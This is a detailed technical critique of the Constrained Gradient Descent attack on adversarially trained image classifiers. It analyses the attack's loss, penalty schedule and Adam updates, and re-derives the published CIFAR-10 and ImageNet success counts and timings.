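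This is good evidence that alternation is common and that it is less frequent with the MD loss, but weaker evidence that alternation causes attacks to fail. Counting stops at the first success, so a loss that succeeds sooner for any other reason would also produce lower counts. Some images may also have no adversarial example with the chosen label within the budget, and attacks on those images would fail whether or not the rivals took turns. A more direct test would check how many of the runs that failed after frequent alternation succeed with the MD loss, but Lin and colleagues don't report this.

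### Why the loss should stop at zero

CGD minimises a weighted sum of a misclassification loss and a penalty for leaving the budget. It helps if each term is zero exactly when its condition holds, because the sum is then zero only for an image that gets the target label and stays within the budget.

The plain Carlini-Wagner loss lacks this property because it keeps falling after the target class has the highest score. If the score for dog is 5 above the next highest, the loss is −5. Adding a budget penalty of 4 gives a total of −1, so the search would favour this over-budget image over one inside the budget on which dog is only just the top class, where the total is 0. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) works out the corresponding ranges for the untargeted margin loss: its sign separates correct predictions from errors, but its value is unbounded in both directions. Cross-entropy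 has a different flaw, since it stays above zero however high the target's score, and reducing it can therefore always conflict with reducing the penalty.

Once dog is the top class, the misclassification part of the MD loss has no gradient, and only the penalty pulls the image back. The minimum of this part is δ rather than zero, because the sum includes the target itself, but a constant doesn't affect the gradient. Carlini and Wagner got the same effect without summing over rivals, by replacing negative values of their loss with zero.

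Carlini and Wagner also argue that a fixed weight works only if the two parts stay roughly in proportion throughout the search, and they found that cross-entropy did poorly at this. In their handwritten-digit experiment, cross-entropy succeeded every time but needed perturbations about 20% to 27% larger than the logit loss did. The MD loss may also have some trouble keeping the parts in proportion, because its gradient shrinks as rivals drop out of the sum.

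For untargeted attacks, Lin and colleagues use

max(Z_y + δ − highest other logit, 0).

In the report's first example, where cat scores 2.0 and dog scores 1.8, this loss is 0.2, and it reaches zero when any other class overtakes cat. Taking the maximum over the other classes is right here because only one of them has to overtake cat, whereas a targeted attack must raise its target above every other class. Stopping the loss at zero makes no difference to Auto-PGD, which has already succeeded by then, but it lets CGD combine the loss with its budget penalty.

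### Later losses

More recent losses were mostly designed for other purposes. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) propose that an untargeted attack maximise a probability margin, which is the highest wrong class's probability minus the correct class's. (They use "MD" for an unrelated method, margin decomposition.) They report stronger results than existing individual attacks on leading CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet defences.

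The idea would not transfer well to a targeted attack. If the attack minimised the top rival's probability minus the target's, raising frog's logit from 2.9 to 3.0 in the worked example would lower the loss from 0.263 to 0.253, so the attack would keep raising frog's logit until it equalled cat's. The weaker of the two losses in Carlini and Wagner's clipping experiment was of this type.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, aim to reduce floating-point error by modifying an earlier loss, MIFPE. MIFPE divides the logits by the gap between the top two before computing cross-entropy. They replace its fixed scaling factor of 1 with one derived from theory, and report that the new version outperforms cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner, DLR and the original MIFPE on three datasets.

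Such scaling might also reduce alternation, though Yu and colleagues did not design it for that. With a factor of 1, the second-highest class always has e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the top class's probability, however large the original logits are. A targeted attack using this scaling would therefore keep acting on both leading rivals, which would break the cycle in the two-pixel example. It is an open question whether it would do as well as the MD loss on real networks. Counting alternations, as Lin and colleagues did, would be a simple first test.

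## How does CGD learn to stay within the budget?

Lin and colleagues publish CGD as pseudocode, which makes it possible to check what replaces PGD's clip and where clipping remains.

### The algorithm, line by line

The attacker supplies the original image, the network, the target label, ε, the number of iterations (100 in the experiments), a starting threshold and a list of checkpoints.

CGD first adds random noise between −1 and 1 to every value and clips the result. At ε = 8/255, about 97% of the noise values exceed the budget, so nearly every pixel value starts at one of its limits. The toy image's first pixel, stored as 153, almost always starts at 145 or 161.

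Write uᵢ = min(xᵢ + ε, 1) and lᵢ = max(xᵢ − ε, 0) for the limits on value i. Each iteration then runs as follows:

1. If the iteration is a checkpoint, halve the threshold.
2. Classify the current image x′ and compute the MD loss, L_cls.
3. For each value, compute the overrun, the distance by which it lies outside its limits: max(x′ᵢ − uᵢ, 0) + max(lᵢ − x′ᵢ, 0).
4. Square the overruns and add them up to get the boundary penalty, L_bnd.
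5. If any single overrun exceeds the threshold, halve the weight w, which starts at 0.1.
6. Compute the gradient of w · L_cls + (1 − w) · L_bnd and update x′.
7. Test a rounded and clipped copy of x′. If it gets the target label, return the copy and stop.

During the search, a value may leave the brightness range as well as the budget. An image file couldn't store a value outside the brightness range, but the network can still process it.

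The first update is a sign step of size ε, followed by a clip. The starting image is within the budget, so the penalty is zero and L_cls alone determines the direction. Lin and colleagues describe this step as a push to the edge of the budget, but by their pseudocode only some of the values reach the edge. For example, the first pixel's original value is 153. If the step makes it brighter, the clip keeps it at 161 if it started there, but a pixel that started at 145 only rises to 153.

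From the second iteration on, CGD no longer clips x′, and an optimiser called Adam sets the size of each move.

### How far the penalty lets a pixel go

Take one pixel at its upper limit, and suppose that L_cls falls at a constant rate of 1 as the pixel gets brighter, on the scale from 0 to 1. If the pixel goes a distance s past the limit, the weighted loss changes by

−w · s + (1 − w) · s².

The first term rewards the move and the second penalises it. The slope is −w + 2(1 − w)s, which is zero at

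s = w / (2(1 − w)).

The pixel settles at this balance point:

| Weight w | Distance outside the limit | In pixel levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0556 | 14.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.0263 | 6.7 |
| 0.025 | 0.0128 | 3.3 |

With ε = 8/255 and the starting weight, the pixel would end up 22 levels from its original value, nearly three times the budget. Halving w roughly halves the overrun, so w has to fall for the search to come close to the permitted region. But only clipping can remove the overrun completely. The squared penalty has no slope at the limit, so with any positive w, even a weak outward push moves the pixel slightly past the limit.

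The balance point's distance outside the limit is proportional to the slope of the classification loss. The toy image's first pixel has a slope of 4, so at w = 0.1 it would settle about 57 levels outside its limit. This helps explain why Lin and colleagues saw the search get stuck with most values inside their limits and a few far outside. They attribute this to local minima of L_bnd, but L_bnd is convex and equals zero only inside the permitted region, so it has no minima outside that region. The points where the search gets stuck must come from the weighted sum, where the values with the steepest slopes settle furthest out.

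The outward push stops once the network gives x′ itself the target label, and resumes when another class scores higher than the target. The search can therefore hover outside the budget, near the border between the two classes.

Carlini and Wagner penalised large changes with a similar sum, but did not square the overrun. In the one-pixel example, an unsquared penalty would push the pixel inwards with a force of 1 − w = 0.9 as soon as it crossed its limit, against an outward push of 0.1. The pixel would stop exactly at the limit, as it would for any slope below 9. Lin and colleagues square the overrun to make the inward pull proportional to it. The pull is then weak just outside the limit, so the search can explore there, but the pixel no longer settles within the budget.

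### How the threshold lowers the weight

The threshold only determines when w falls. It doesn't loosen the budget, because L_bnd counts every overrun from the ε limit, whatever the threshold is. The algorithm compares the threshold with the overrun, so a threshold of 1.5ε allows a total change of 2.5ε before w falls.

Lin and colleagues chose the settings by grid search, separately for each defence. They tried starting thresholds from 0.5ε to 9ε, starting weights from 0.01 to 0.5 and checkpoint intervals from 5 to 30 iterations. A weight of 0.1 and an interval of 15 worked best for every defence. The best starting threshold was 1.5ε for six of the seven CIFAR-10 models, 5ε for the model from Ding and co-authors, and 8ε for the ImageNet models. Lin and colleagues defend this tuning by arguing that a white-box attacker is free to fit the attack to the model. Auto-PGD, by comparison, requires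 the user to set only the number of iterations.

They don't explain why ImageNet needs such a high threshold. The MD loss may be part of the reason. With a thousand classes, its sum could have much steeper slopes than on CIFAR-10, so pixels would move further out, and a low threshold would cut w almost immediately.

The table below follows the pixel with a slope of 1 through a run at ε = 8/255. It assumes that the threshold starts at 1.5ε, that checkpoints occur at iterations 15, 30 and so on, and that the pixel settles at its new balance point as soon as w changes.

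| Iterations | Threshold (levels) | Weight w | Overrun at balance (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–14 | 12 | 0.05 | 6.7 |
| 15–29 | 6 | 0.025 | 3.3 |
| 30–44 | 3 | 0.0125 | 1.6 |
| 45–59 | 1.5 | 0.0063 | 0.8 |
| 60–74 | 0.75 | 0.0031 | 0.4 |
| 75–89 | 0.375 | 0.0016 | 0.2 |
| 90–100 | 0.1875 | 0.0008 | 0.1 |

At w = 0.1 the pixel would settle at 14.2 levels, which is above the first threshold, so w soon drops to 0.05. After that, each checkpoint requires one more halving of w. From iteration 60 the pixel exceeds its limit by less than half a level, so rounding alone brings it back. If the threshold starts higher, it also ends higher. On ImageNet at ε = 8/255, it starts at 64 levels and is still a full level after six halvings.

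Carlini and Wagner adjust the weight on misclassification in the opposite direction, starting very low and doubling it until the attack succeeds. They start low because a large weight makes the first steps greedy, reducing the misclassification loss by the easiest route regardless of the size of the change. In 70% of cases in their ℓ2 experiments, the smallest weight that worked gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one found. Finding that weight takes several complete runs. CGD starts with a higher weight and reduces it during a single run, which takes much less computation but risks the greedy early steps that Carlini and Wagner were trying to avoid.

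### What Adam does with the gradient

Lin and colleagues argue that the size of the gradient, which PGD ignores, indicates how much it would help to change a value, and that using it avoids needlessly long steps across the boundary. They therefore use Adam, a standard optimiser for training neural networks, which keeps two running averages for each value: one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. The value then moves by

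step size × average gradient / √(average squared gradient).

The division removes much of the information about the gradients' size. If one pixel's gradient stays at 4 and another's stays at 1, Adam moves both pixels by the same amount. Its first update is almost a sign step.

A gradient's consistency over time matters much more. If a pixel's gradient alternates between +1 and −1, its running average stays close to zero, and with Adam's usual settings the moves soon shrink to about 5% of the step size. PGD would move the pixel back and forth by the full step every time. Adam should therefore damp the cycles in which PGD can alternate between two images, whether or not a penalty replaces the clip.

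Carlini and Wagner compared Adam with plain gradient descent and with gradient descent plus momentum. All three found solutions of the same quality, but Adam found them much faster. This speed may matter more for CGD, which has 100 iterations, than it did for Carlini and Wagner, who allowed 10,000 for each weight.

The pseudocode doesn't specify Adam's step size, which affects how far a pixel moves before the penalty reverses its direction. With a step size of 0.01 and a steady gradient, a pixel moves roughly 2.5 levels per iteration, so it could pass a 12-level threshold in about five iterations.

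### Where clipping remains

CGD still clips the random start, the first step and, in every iteration, the copy it tests, although Lin and colleagues call clipping "ad hoc" and say that CGD satisfies the budget "in a principled manner", as part of the optimisation. From the second iteration on, CGD does not clip between one search step and the next.

Removing that clip helps an optimiser with momentum. Carlini and Wagner point out that clipping changes the input to the next iteration unexpectedly, which can interfere with a complicated update rule. Their alternative was to clip inside the function being minimised, but this creates flat spots. Once a pixel is well past its limit, small changes to it do not affect the loss, so the gradient does not push it back. CGD avoids both problems because nothing alters x′ between updates and the penalty decreases towards the permitted region from everywhere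 outside it.

The claim that the attack learns to stay within the budget is harder to assess. A run can succeed at any stage, even when x′ is ten levels outside the budget and only its clipped copy is within it. In such a run, the clip enforces the budget and the penalty has had little effect. Lin and colleagues report how many attacks succeed but not how far outside the budget x′ was at the time. Recording the largest overrun at each success would show how often x′ itself had returned to the budget.

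The penalty makes the final clip less disruptive. Lin and colleagues note that when x′ is very close to the boundary, clipping hardly changes the logits, so an attack that succeeds just outside the budget is likely to still succeed after clipping. Rounding also seems to have little effect on success. When they added a second test copy that rounds each value in a direction chosen from the gradient, the attacks took 8.9% to 13.1% longer and succeeded at most 0.04% more often.

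It is fair to call the loss "principled", since its minimum matches the attacker's two goals. The term fits the schedule less well, because a grid search sets the starting weight, the starting threshold and the checkpoint interval, and the halving is a fixed rule, whereas multiplier methods adjust the weight according to the size of the violation. For an ℓ∞ budget, the clip that CGD replaces is also an exact projection, and a short enough clipped sign step never raises the loss.

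### What a detour can gain

A search outside the budget can help if the permitted region contains a barrier. Suppose two pixels may each change by up to eight levels, and that L_cls has these values:

| | Second pixel at +8 | Second pixel at 0 | Second pixel at −8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel at +8 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| First pixel at +12 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

PGD with short steps can get stuck with both pixels at +8, because darkening the second pixel would first raise the loss from 1 to 3. If the first pixel can move to +12, the loss instead falls steadily as the second pixel goes from +8 to −8. Clipping the first pixel back to +8 then gives an image within the budget with a loss of zero, so the attack succeeds.

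The same detour can also mislead the search. Suppose the bottom-right loss is still 0 but the top-right loss is 2. The gradients along the detour could be the same, but the clipped image would now be worse than the one PGD was stuck on. A gradient taken outside the budget is computed at an image the attack can't return, so it is useful only if the network behaves similarly just inside the budget.

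Unlike CGD, Raw Gradient Descent, the method in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, needs no penalty. Its hidden copy of the perturbation can leave the budget, but it computes every gradient at the clipped image. The paper compares three attacks, each with seven steps and a tuned step size: ordinary PGD, PGD without the sign function, and Raw Gradient Descent. In all 19 combinations of model and budget, Raw Gradient Descent lowered robust accuracy by 0.08 to 5.74 percentage points more than PGD without the sign function.

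Compared with ordinary PGD, however, the gain was between 0 and 1.15 points, with a median of 0.33. The hidden copy seems mainly to repair the damage that clipping does to raw gradients, which a sign step largely avoids. CGD also drops the sign function, so part of the benefit of leaving the budget may be that it makes CGD's own update rule work. The comparison is indirect because Adam rescales its gradients and Raw Gradient Descent does not.

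An attack can also search outside the budget and still use exact projection. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) study the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the absolute changes to all the values. They observe that the best images tend to lie on low-dimensional faces of the permitted region, such as its corners and edges, which a search may need many iterations to find. The same images lie in the interior of a larger region, so their attack spends the first 30% of its iterations within a budget of 3ε, the next 30% within 2ε and the last 40% within ε. Each time the budget shrinks, the attack projects its result onto the smaller region.

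In untargeted attacks on two CIFAR-10 models, this version found images with a higher loss and lowered robust accuracy further than the same attack kept within ε throughout. Croce and Hein report that the wider search gives such a good starting point that a few steps within the real budget are enough to beat the other methods. This is good evidence that temporarily exceeding the budget can help, and doing so requires neither a penalty nor a weight. The benefit may be smaller under ℓ∞, where a sign step and a clip reach a corner of the region very quickly.

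### How the schedule can fail

CGD can lose time even on a problem that PGD solves easily. Suppose the four-pixel cat has the same slopes of 4, 3, 2 and 1, but cat leads dog by 0.3 instead of 0.2. If the first iteration leaves the first two pixels at their best limits and the other two at their original values, dog gains 7 × 8/255 ≈ 0.22.

PGD keeps the first two pixels where they are and moves the others by 2.55 levels a step. After three steps, dog has gained 0.31 and the attack succeeds. In CGD all four pixels keep moving. If they move at the same speed, dog overtakes cat in x′ after 2.05 levels, and L_cls drops to zero. But part of dog's gain comes from the first two pixels going past their limits. In the clipped copy dog has gained only 0.24, so the prediction is still cat, and L_cls no longer pushes the last two pixels towards their limits. The penalty has to pull the first two back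 before L_cls starts pushing again. CGD should still find a solution here, because the loss is convex and one exists within the budget, but it may need more iterations.

A second weakness is that one stray value can lower the weight w for the whole image. An ImageNet picture, at the size Lin and colleagues use, has 150,528 values. If one of them lies beyond the threshold, w halves in every iteration until that value returns, and momentum can delay the return. The weight never rises again. Ten such iterations in a row reduce it from 0.1 to about 0.0001.

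Adam doesn't fully compensate for such a small weight. With its usual settings, it averages squared gradients over many more than 100 iterations, so large early gradients keep the later steps small. If w falls from 0.1 to 0.0001 after ten iterations and the slopes stay the same, values inside their limits eventually move by less than 1% of the step size. By then the search for a better image has almost stopped, and most of the remaining movement comes from the penalty.

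The weight can also stay too high, because the threshold test depends on the largest overrun rather than the total. Suppose all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture have a slope of 0.1. At w = 0.1, each settles 1.4 levels outside its limit, and with the schedule in the table above, none exceeds the threshold until iteration 60. Together these overruns lower L_cls by about 1.7, but clipping removes that entire reduction. For more than half the run, x′ could therefore get the target label by a comfortable margin while its clipped copy does not.

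## How much stronger is CGD, and where does the gain come from?

In Lin and colleagues' 2022 experiments, CGD found more targeted adversarial examples than any version of Auto-PGD they tested. Most of that lead comes from the MD loss, which Auto-PGD can also use. Switching from Auto-PGD to CGD accounts for a little over a third of the lead on CIFAR-10 and about a tenth on ImageNet. That switch also changes several things besides how the attack treats the budget.

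### The 2022 experiments

The CIFAR-10 tests used seven adversarially trained models from 2019 and 2020, all trained at ε = 8/255. Lin and colleagues attacked them at 8/255 and 16/255. For ImageNet they used two models from Salman and co-authors, one trained at 4/255 and the other at 8/255, and attacked each only at the ε used to train it. A difference between the two ImageNet results could therefore come from the model or from ε.

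The experiments compared CGD, which uses the MD loss, with four versions of Auto-PGD, using either the cross-entropy, DLR, Carlini-Wagner or MD loss. Every attack ran for 100 iterations, Auto-PGD's default.

Each CIFAR-10 image got one fixed, randomly chosen target label and 20 random starts. Each ImageNet image got five targets and five starts. Each attack therefore made 280 sets of 10,000 attempts on CIFAR-10 and 50 sets of 50,000 on ImageNet. Lin and colleagues used more targets on ImageNet because 50,000 images can't cover its 999,000 possible pairs of correct and target class. They also observed that some pairs are much easier than others. For example, an image of an African crocodile is far easier to get misclassified as an American alligator than as a thunder snake.

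### What the percentages compare

The published abstract reports that CGD outperforms earlier attacks by 0.9–4.2% on CIFAR-10 and 8.6–13.6% on ImageNet. An earlier version gave 1.5–4.2% and 8.2–14.9%. The results section gives 1.2–5.1% for CIFAR-10 at 16/255, and 11.0% and 13.6% for the two ImageNet models. The introduction also gives a range of 0.3–1.3%, but that range compares CGD with Auto-PGD using the MD loss.

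All of these are relative increases in the number of successes, not percentage points. For example, if an attack goes from 1,000 successes in 10,000 attempts to 1,030, it has improved by 3%, although its success rate has risen only from 10% to 10.3%.

Readers can check the CIFAR-10 ranges because Lin and colleagues report how often the weakest attack succeeded on each model and, for every pair of attacks, how many examples one found and the other missed. On the model from Ding and co-authors at 16/255, the weakest attack was Auto-PGD with DLR, which averaged 5,997 successes in 10,000 attempts. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy found 522 examples that DLR missed and missed 258 that DLR found, so it had 5,997 + 522 − 258 = 6,261 successes. The same arithmetic gives 6,094 for Carlini-Wagner and 6,405 for CGD.

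The 5.1% at the top of the range comes from this model and is CGD's lead over Auto-PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss (311 / 6,094). Lin and colleagues describe it as the lead over the best version of Auto-PGD without the MD loss, but Auto-PGD did better with cross-entropy on this model, and CGD's lead over that version is 2.3% (144 / 6,261).

Calculated from the counts, CGD's average lead over the strongest older loss for each model is 1.2% to 2.8% at 16/255 and 2.3% to 3.6% at 8/255. None of these averages matches the abstract's 0.9% or 4.2%. Those figures could be extremes from single sets of attempts, but that wouldn't explain the ImageNet range, whose upper end is an average. Its lower end, 8.6%, doesn't match either ImageNet average in the results section.

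### How much comes from the loss

The table below splits CGD's lead into two steps. The first replaces the strongest older loss with the MD loss while keeping Auto-PGD, and the second replaces Auto-PGD with CGD, still using the MD loss. The figures are average successes per 10,000 attempts, calculated from the paper's counts, and may be off by one or two because of rounding. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between CGD and Auto-PGD with the MD loss.

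| CIFAR-10 model (first author) | Best older loss, 8/255 | MD loss adds | CGD adds | Best older loss, 16/255 | MD loss adds | CGD adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | 2,461 | 11 | 59* | 6,261 | 110 | 34 |
| Wong | 1,633 | 30 | 22* | 6,233 | 88 | 49* |
| Hendrycks | 1,080 | 35 | 5 | 4,698 | 80 | 16 |
| Wang | 1,195 | 27 | 1 | 4,946 | 75 | 63* |
| Sehwag | 1,166 | 29 | 5 | 4,816 | 28 | 28* |
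| Carmon | 1,076 | 28 | 4* | 4,777 | 27 | 34* |
| Wu | 998 | 27 | 8* | 3,976 | 27 | 47* |

At 16/255, the MD loss adds 435 successes across the seven models and CGD adds another 271. The split varies a lot by model. CGD adds more than the MD loss does on the models from Carmon and Wu, but only a fifth as much on the one from Hendrycks.

At 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10, the loss adds 187 adversarial examples across the seven models and CGD adds 104, but 59 of those 104 come from Ding's model. On five of the models, CGD finds at most eight more examples in 10,000 attempts than Auto-PGD does with the same loss. The paper's introduction gives a range of 0.3–1.3% for this comparison, which fits the counts at 16/255 but not at 8/255, where the gain runs from about 0.1% on Wang's model to 2.4% on Ding's.

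The split also depends on the order of the steps. The table always adds the MD loss before CGD, and Lin and colleagues never ran a targeted CGD with one of the older losses. If either change alone would make some of the same failed attempts succeed, those successes count toward the loss's share. The table could therefore understate what CGD would add to an attack that still used the Carlini-Wagner loss.

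### How reliable is the smaller step?

Lin and colleagues compared CGD with Auto-PGD using the MD loss in 16 Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, one for each combination of model and budget. Each test compared how many times the two attacks succeeded on each image, out of 20 attempts on CIFAR-10 or 25 on ImageNet. After correction for running 16 tests, the significance threshold was p < 0.003125. CGD was significantly better in 11 tests, including both on ImageNet. Two of the 11 p-values, for the models from Carmon and Wu at 8/255, were just below the threshold and round to 0.003. CGD was significantly better than the best of the three older losses in all 16 comparisons.

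One of the five results that fell short of statistical significance was on Ding's model at 16/255, where the p-value was 0.09. This seems odd at first, because CGD averaged 34 more successes per set. It must also have won at least 19 of the 20 sets on this model, since it won 139 of 140 across the seven models at this budget.

The 20 sets reuse the same images with the same targets, so CGD's wins in nearly all of them show only that its lead on these images doesn't depend on a lucky start. The Wilcoxon test instead treats the images as the sample, to check whether the lead would probably hold on others. In an average set, CGD succeeded on 199 images that Auto-PGD missed, while Auto-PGD succeeded on 165 that CGD missed. With so many images on each side, Auto-PGD might have done better than CGD on a different collection.

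At 8/255, some of the comparisons depend on very few images. The rank sum for Wang's model is 279,327. Nearly every rank that counts is close to 10,000, so the sum represents only about 28 images on which one attack did better than the other.

### The ImageNet counts

CGD's largest relative gain is on ImageNet, at 13.6% over Carlini-Wagner at 8/255. In this test, CGD found 46 examples per set that Carlini-Wagner missed and missed 3 that Carlini-Wagner found, a net gain of 43. If 43 is 13.6% of Carlini-Wagner's successes, Carlini-Wagner succeeded about 316 times in 50,000 attempts, or about 0.6% of the time.

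That rate is probably too low, because the paper's ImageNet counts are inconsistent. Lin and colleagues also count the examples that only one of the five attacks found, and for CGD at 8/255 they give 43 per set (unrelated to the other 43). Auto-PGD with the MD loss must have missed all 43, but the pairwise counts show only 13 examples that it missed and CGD found.

The significance test suggests that the error is in the pairwise counts. Its rank sum is 22,184,577, and with 50,000 images no rank can exceed 50,000, so the same attack must have done better on at least 444 images. But at 13 per set, the 25 sets would contain at most about 337 attempts in which CGD succeeded and Auto-PGD failed, and even fewer of the reverse. The test at 4/255 conflicts with the counts in the same way.

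The figures are consistent if all the pairwise ImageNet counts are too small by a factor of five. The gain would then be about 215 successes per 50,000 attempts, and the older attack's success rate would be about 3%. The experiment used five targets and five starts, so a factor of five could easily have been left out, but this is a guess.

If all the counts were off by the same factor, the split of the gain between the MD loss and CGD would not change. At 8/255, the MD loss adds 38 to the pairwise count and CGD adds 4, so the loss accounts for about nine-tenths of the gain. At 4/255, they add 11 and 2, which are too small to give more than a rough proportion. Even the 13.6% relative gain raises the success rate by less than half a percentage point on either scale.

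### Running time

CGD was also faster than Auto-PGD. Lin and colleagues timed each attack on batches of 512 CIFAR-10 images or 10 ImageNet images, and CGD took 11.4% to 18.8% less time on average, depending on the model. On Ding's model, CGD took 22.0 seconds per batch, while the four versions of Auto-PGD took 26.4 to 26.9. On Wang's model, CGD took 103.3 seconds and Auto-PGD took 116.2 to 117.1. On ImageNet, CGD took 6.4 seconds and Auto-PGD took 7.7 or 7.8.

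Each iteration of CGD must take less time than one of Auto-PGD. On ImageNet, nearly every attempt fails and so runs for all 100 iterations, yet CGD still saves about 17% of the time. CGD might also save time by succeeding in fewer iterations, but this can't explain much of the saving on ImageNet. The saving doesn't come from the MD loss, since Auto-PGD took about as long with that loss as with the others.

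Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference in running time. In their pseudocode, each iteration makes two forward passes through the network (one for the search and one to test the rounded image) and one backward pass to compute the gradient. They don't say how many passes Auto-PGD makes per iteration, so the difference could come from the algorithms or from the code. The penalty is unlikely to save time, because both it and the clip take very little computation compared with a pass through the network.

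CGD could run about 113 to 123 iterations in the time Auto-PGD needs for 100. That's an advantage for anyone who already has CGD's settings, but the timings don't include the search for them. Trying even three values for each of the three settings would mean testing 27 combinations on every model.

### The untargeted version

In the untargeted experiments, Lin and colleagues ran both CGD and Auto-PGD with their modified Carlini-Wagner loss, which stops at zero. They also ran Auto-PGD with DLR, but CGD's closest competitor was Auto-PGD with the modified loss. They attacked the same seven CIFAR-10 models at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, with five random starts.

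CGD found 0.3% to 2% more adversarial examples on average than the previous best attack. When CGD and Auto-PGD used the same loss, CGD did better in 28 of 35 sets at 4/255, 31 of 35 at 8/255 and all 35 at 16/255. The loss can't explain these wins, so the method itself seems to help.

In the untargeted tests, as in the targeted ones, CGD's advantage is most consistent at the largest budget. This may be because a wider permitted region contains more barriers that a search can get around by leaving the region, but larger budgets also produce more successes of every kind, and Lin and colleagues didn't test for a cause. They report no significance tests for the untargeted results either. The 35 sets at each budget come from five starts on each of seven models, so the seven sets that CGD failed to win at 4/255 could come from as few as two models.

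### What else changes between Auto-PGD and CGD

Even with the same loss, the two attacks differ in more than their treatment of the budget:

- CGD moves with Adam, while Auto-PGD takes sign steps with momentum.
- CGD's starting noise puts nearly every pixel value at one of its limits.
- CGD opens with a sign step of ε, half the length of Auto-PGD's first step.
- Auto-PGD goes back to its best image whenever it halves its step size, and CGD never goes back.
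- Lin and colleagues tuned CGD for each model, while Auto-PGD ran with its standard settings.

Lin and colleagues report no ablation, a test that changes one of these things and keeps the rest fixed. The obvious comparison would be an attack that used Adam and the MD loss but clipped after every step, because it would differ from CGD mainly in having no penalty. Without that comparison, the "CGD adds" columns measure only the combined effect of all the changes.

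The effects of such changes don't simply add up. *Rethinking PGD Attack* shows this for models from the same Ding and Wong papers. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent after seven steps of an untargeted attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. The last column is Raw Gradient Descent.

| Model and budget | Signs, clipped | Raw gradients, clipped | Raw gradients, unclipped copy |
|---|---|---|---|
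| Ding, 8/255 | 52.64 | 53.98 | 52.56 |
| Ding, 16/255 | 37.53 | 40.93 | 37.19 |
| Wong, 8/255 | 47.45 | 47.50 | 47.31 |
| Wong, 16/255 | 13.32 | 14.98 | 12.99 |

On Ding's model at 16/255, dropping the sign function makes the attack 3.40 points worse, and using the unclipped copy then makes it 3.74 points better, for a net gain of 0.34 points. The first and last columns alone would show only the net gain. The comparison between Auto-PGD and CGD has no intermediate columns, so it can't show the separate effects of the changes between them.

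The number of iterations could also matter. On another CIFAR-10 model, Raw Gradient Descent was 9.9 points ahead of PGD after one step (55.65% against 65.51%) but only 0.3 points ahead after seven. Part of the early gap may be because PGD started from random noise and Raw Gradient Descent from the original image. Lin and colleagues compare CGD and Auto-PGD only at 100 iterations. In a longer run, CGD's lead might shrink if Auto-PGD is merely slower to reach the same images, or it might grow.

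Tuning matters most at 8/255, where CGD's leads are small. Lin and colleagues don't say which images they used for the grid search. If they used the test images, the reported gains are somewhat inflated, because the setting that scored best did so partly by happening to suit those images. That alone could produce a lead of one to eight successes in 10,000, though the leads of 47 to 63 on some models at 16/255 are harder to explain this way. They argue that a white-box attacker may tune freely, which is sound for measuring how vulnerable a model is, but testing whether a penalty beats a clip would require tuning both attacks equally.

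### Successes that other attacks miss

Each of the five attacks found some examples that the other four missed, which the net counts don't show. At 16/255, CGD had 40 to 79 such examples per set, depending on the model. On six of the seven models, no other attack had more than 21. On Ding's model, Auto-PGD with DLR also had 79, although it was the weakest attack there overall.

CGD is therefore more useful as an addition to Auto-PGD than as a replacement for it. On Ding's model at 16/255, running CGD instead of Auto-PGD with the MD loss gains 34 successes, while running both gains 199. Much of that larger gain would come from any second attack, since adding DLR instead of CGD gains 177. The choice of second attack matters more on Wang's model, where adding CGD gains 121 successes and adding the best of the older losses gains 58.

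Some of the disagreement between attacks is due to chance. Lin and colleagues found that the same attack succeeds on slightly different images each time it starts from new random noise. At 8/255, the attacks succeed on many more of the same images. On Wong's model, Auto-PGD with the MD loss found only three examples per set that CGD missed, out of more than 1,600.

### Independent tests

The group that designed CGD reported all the gains described above, and no independent re-test appears to have been published. Tel Aviv University's page for the paper by Lin and colleagues listed one citation in Scopus as of March 2026. Scopus doesn't index every publication, so other researchers may have used the attack without being counted.

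*CGDTest* (Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for testing neural networks that also uses a method called constrained gradient descent. It turns conditions written by the user into a loss and adds that to a misclassification loss. But it has no shrinking threshold or falling weight, so its results are weak evidence about the attack by Lin and colleagues.

Nagisetty and colleagues' results allow a loose comparison between penalties and projection. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, they scored each tool by its total running time, counting each failure as twice the 600-second limit. CGDTest scored 18,476 seconds, about 6% worse than AutoAttack's 17,459 but better than the basic iterative method's 23,121. AutoAttack is a set of attacks that includes Auto-PGD.

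## What makes a constrained attack principled, and do more rigorous solvers do better?

Lin and colleagues call CGD's treatment of the budget "principled". The word could mean at least four things:

- The objective matches the attacker's goal, so only a successful image gets the best possible score.
- The returned image is exactly feasible.
- Each update takes the constraint into account when choosing where to move.
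- The attack tests for convergence, so an evaluator can tell a finished search from an unfinished one.

An attack can meet some of these standards and miss others, and none of them guarantees more successes.

### When has a constrained search converged?

Without constraints, a search for the lowest loss can stop when the gradient is zero. With constraints, the best image often lies against a limit, where the gradient isn't zero. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions cover this case. Let L be the loss and write each constraint as cⱼ(x′) ≤ 0. The conditions hold at x′ if there are numbers λⱼ, called multipliers, such that:

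- cⱼ(x′) ≤ 0 for every j, so the image is feasible
- λⱼ ≥ 0, so a limit can only push inwards
- λⱼ = 0 unless cⱼ(x′) = 0, so only a limit that the image touches can push
- ∇L + Σ λⱼ∇cⱼ = 0, so the pushes exactly balance the slope of the loss

Any small move that would lower the loss, to first order, would also break a limit. This is easy to check when the limits apply to single pixel values. The slope of the loss must be zero for a value between its limits, while for a value at a limit it must either be zero or show that the loss would fall only if the value moved past that limit.

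In the four-pixel example, PGD's final image changes the pixels by +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels and meets the conditions with multipliers of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Each multiplier is the rate at which the loss would fall as that pixel's limit is loosened, so moving every limit out by one level would lower the loss by a further (4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/255 ≈ 0.04.

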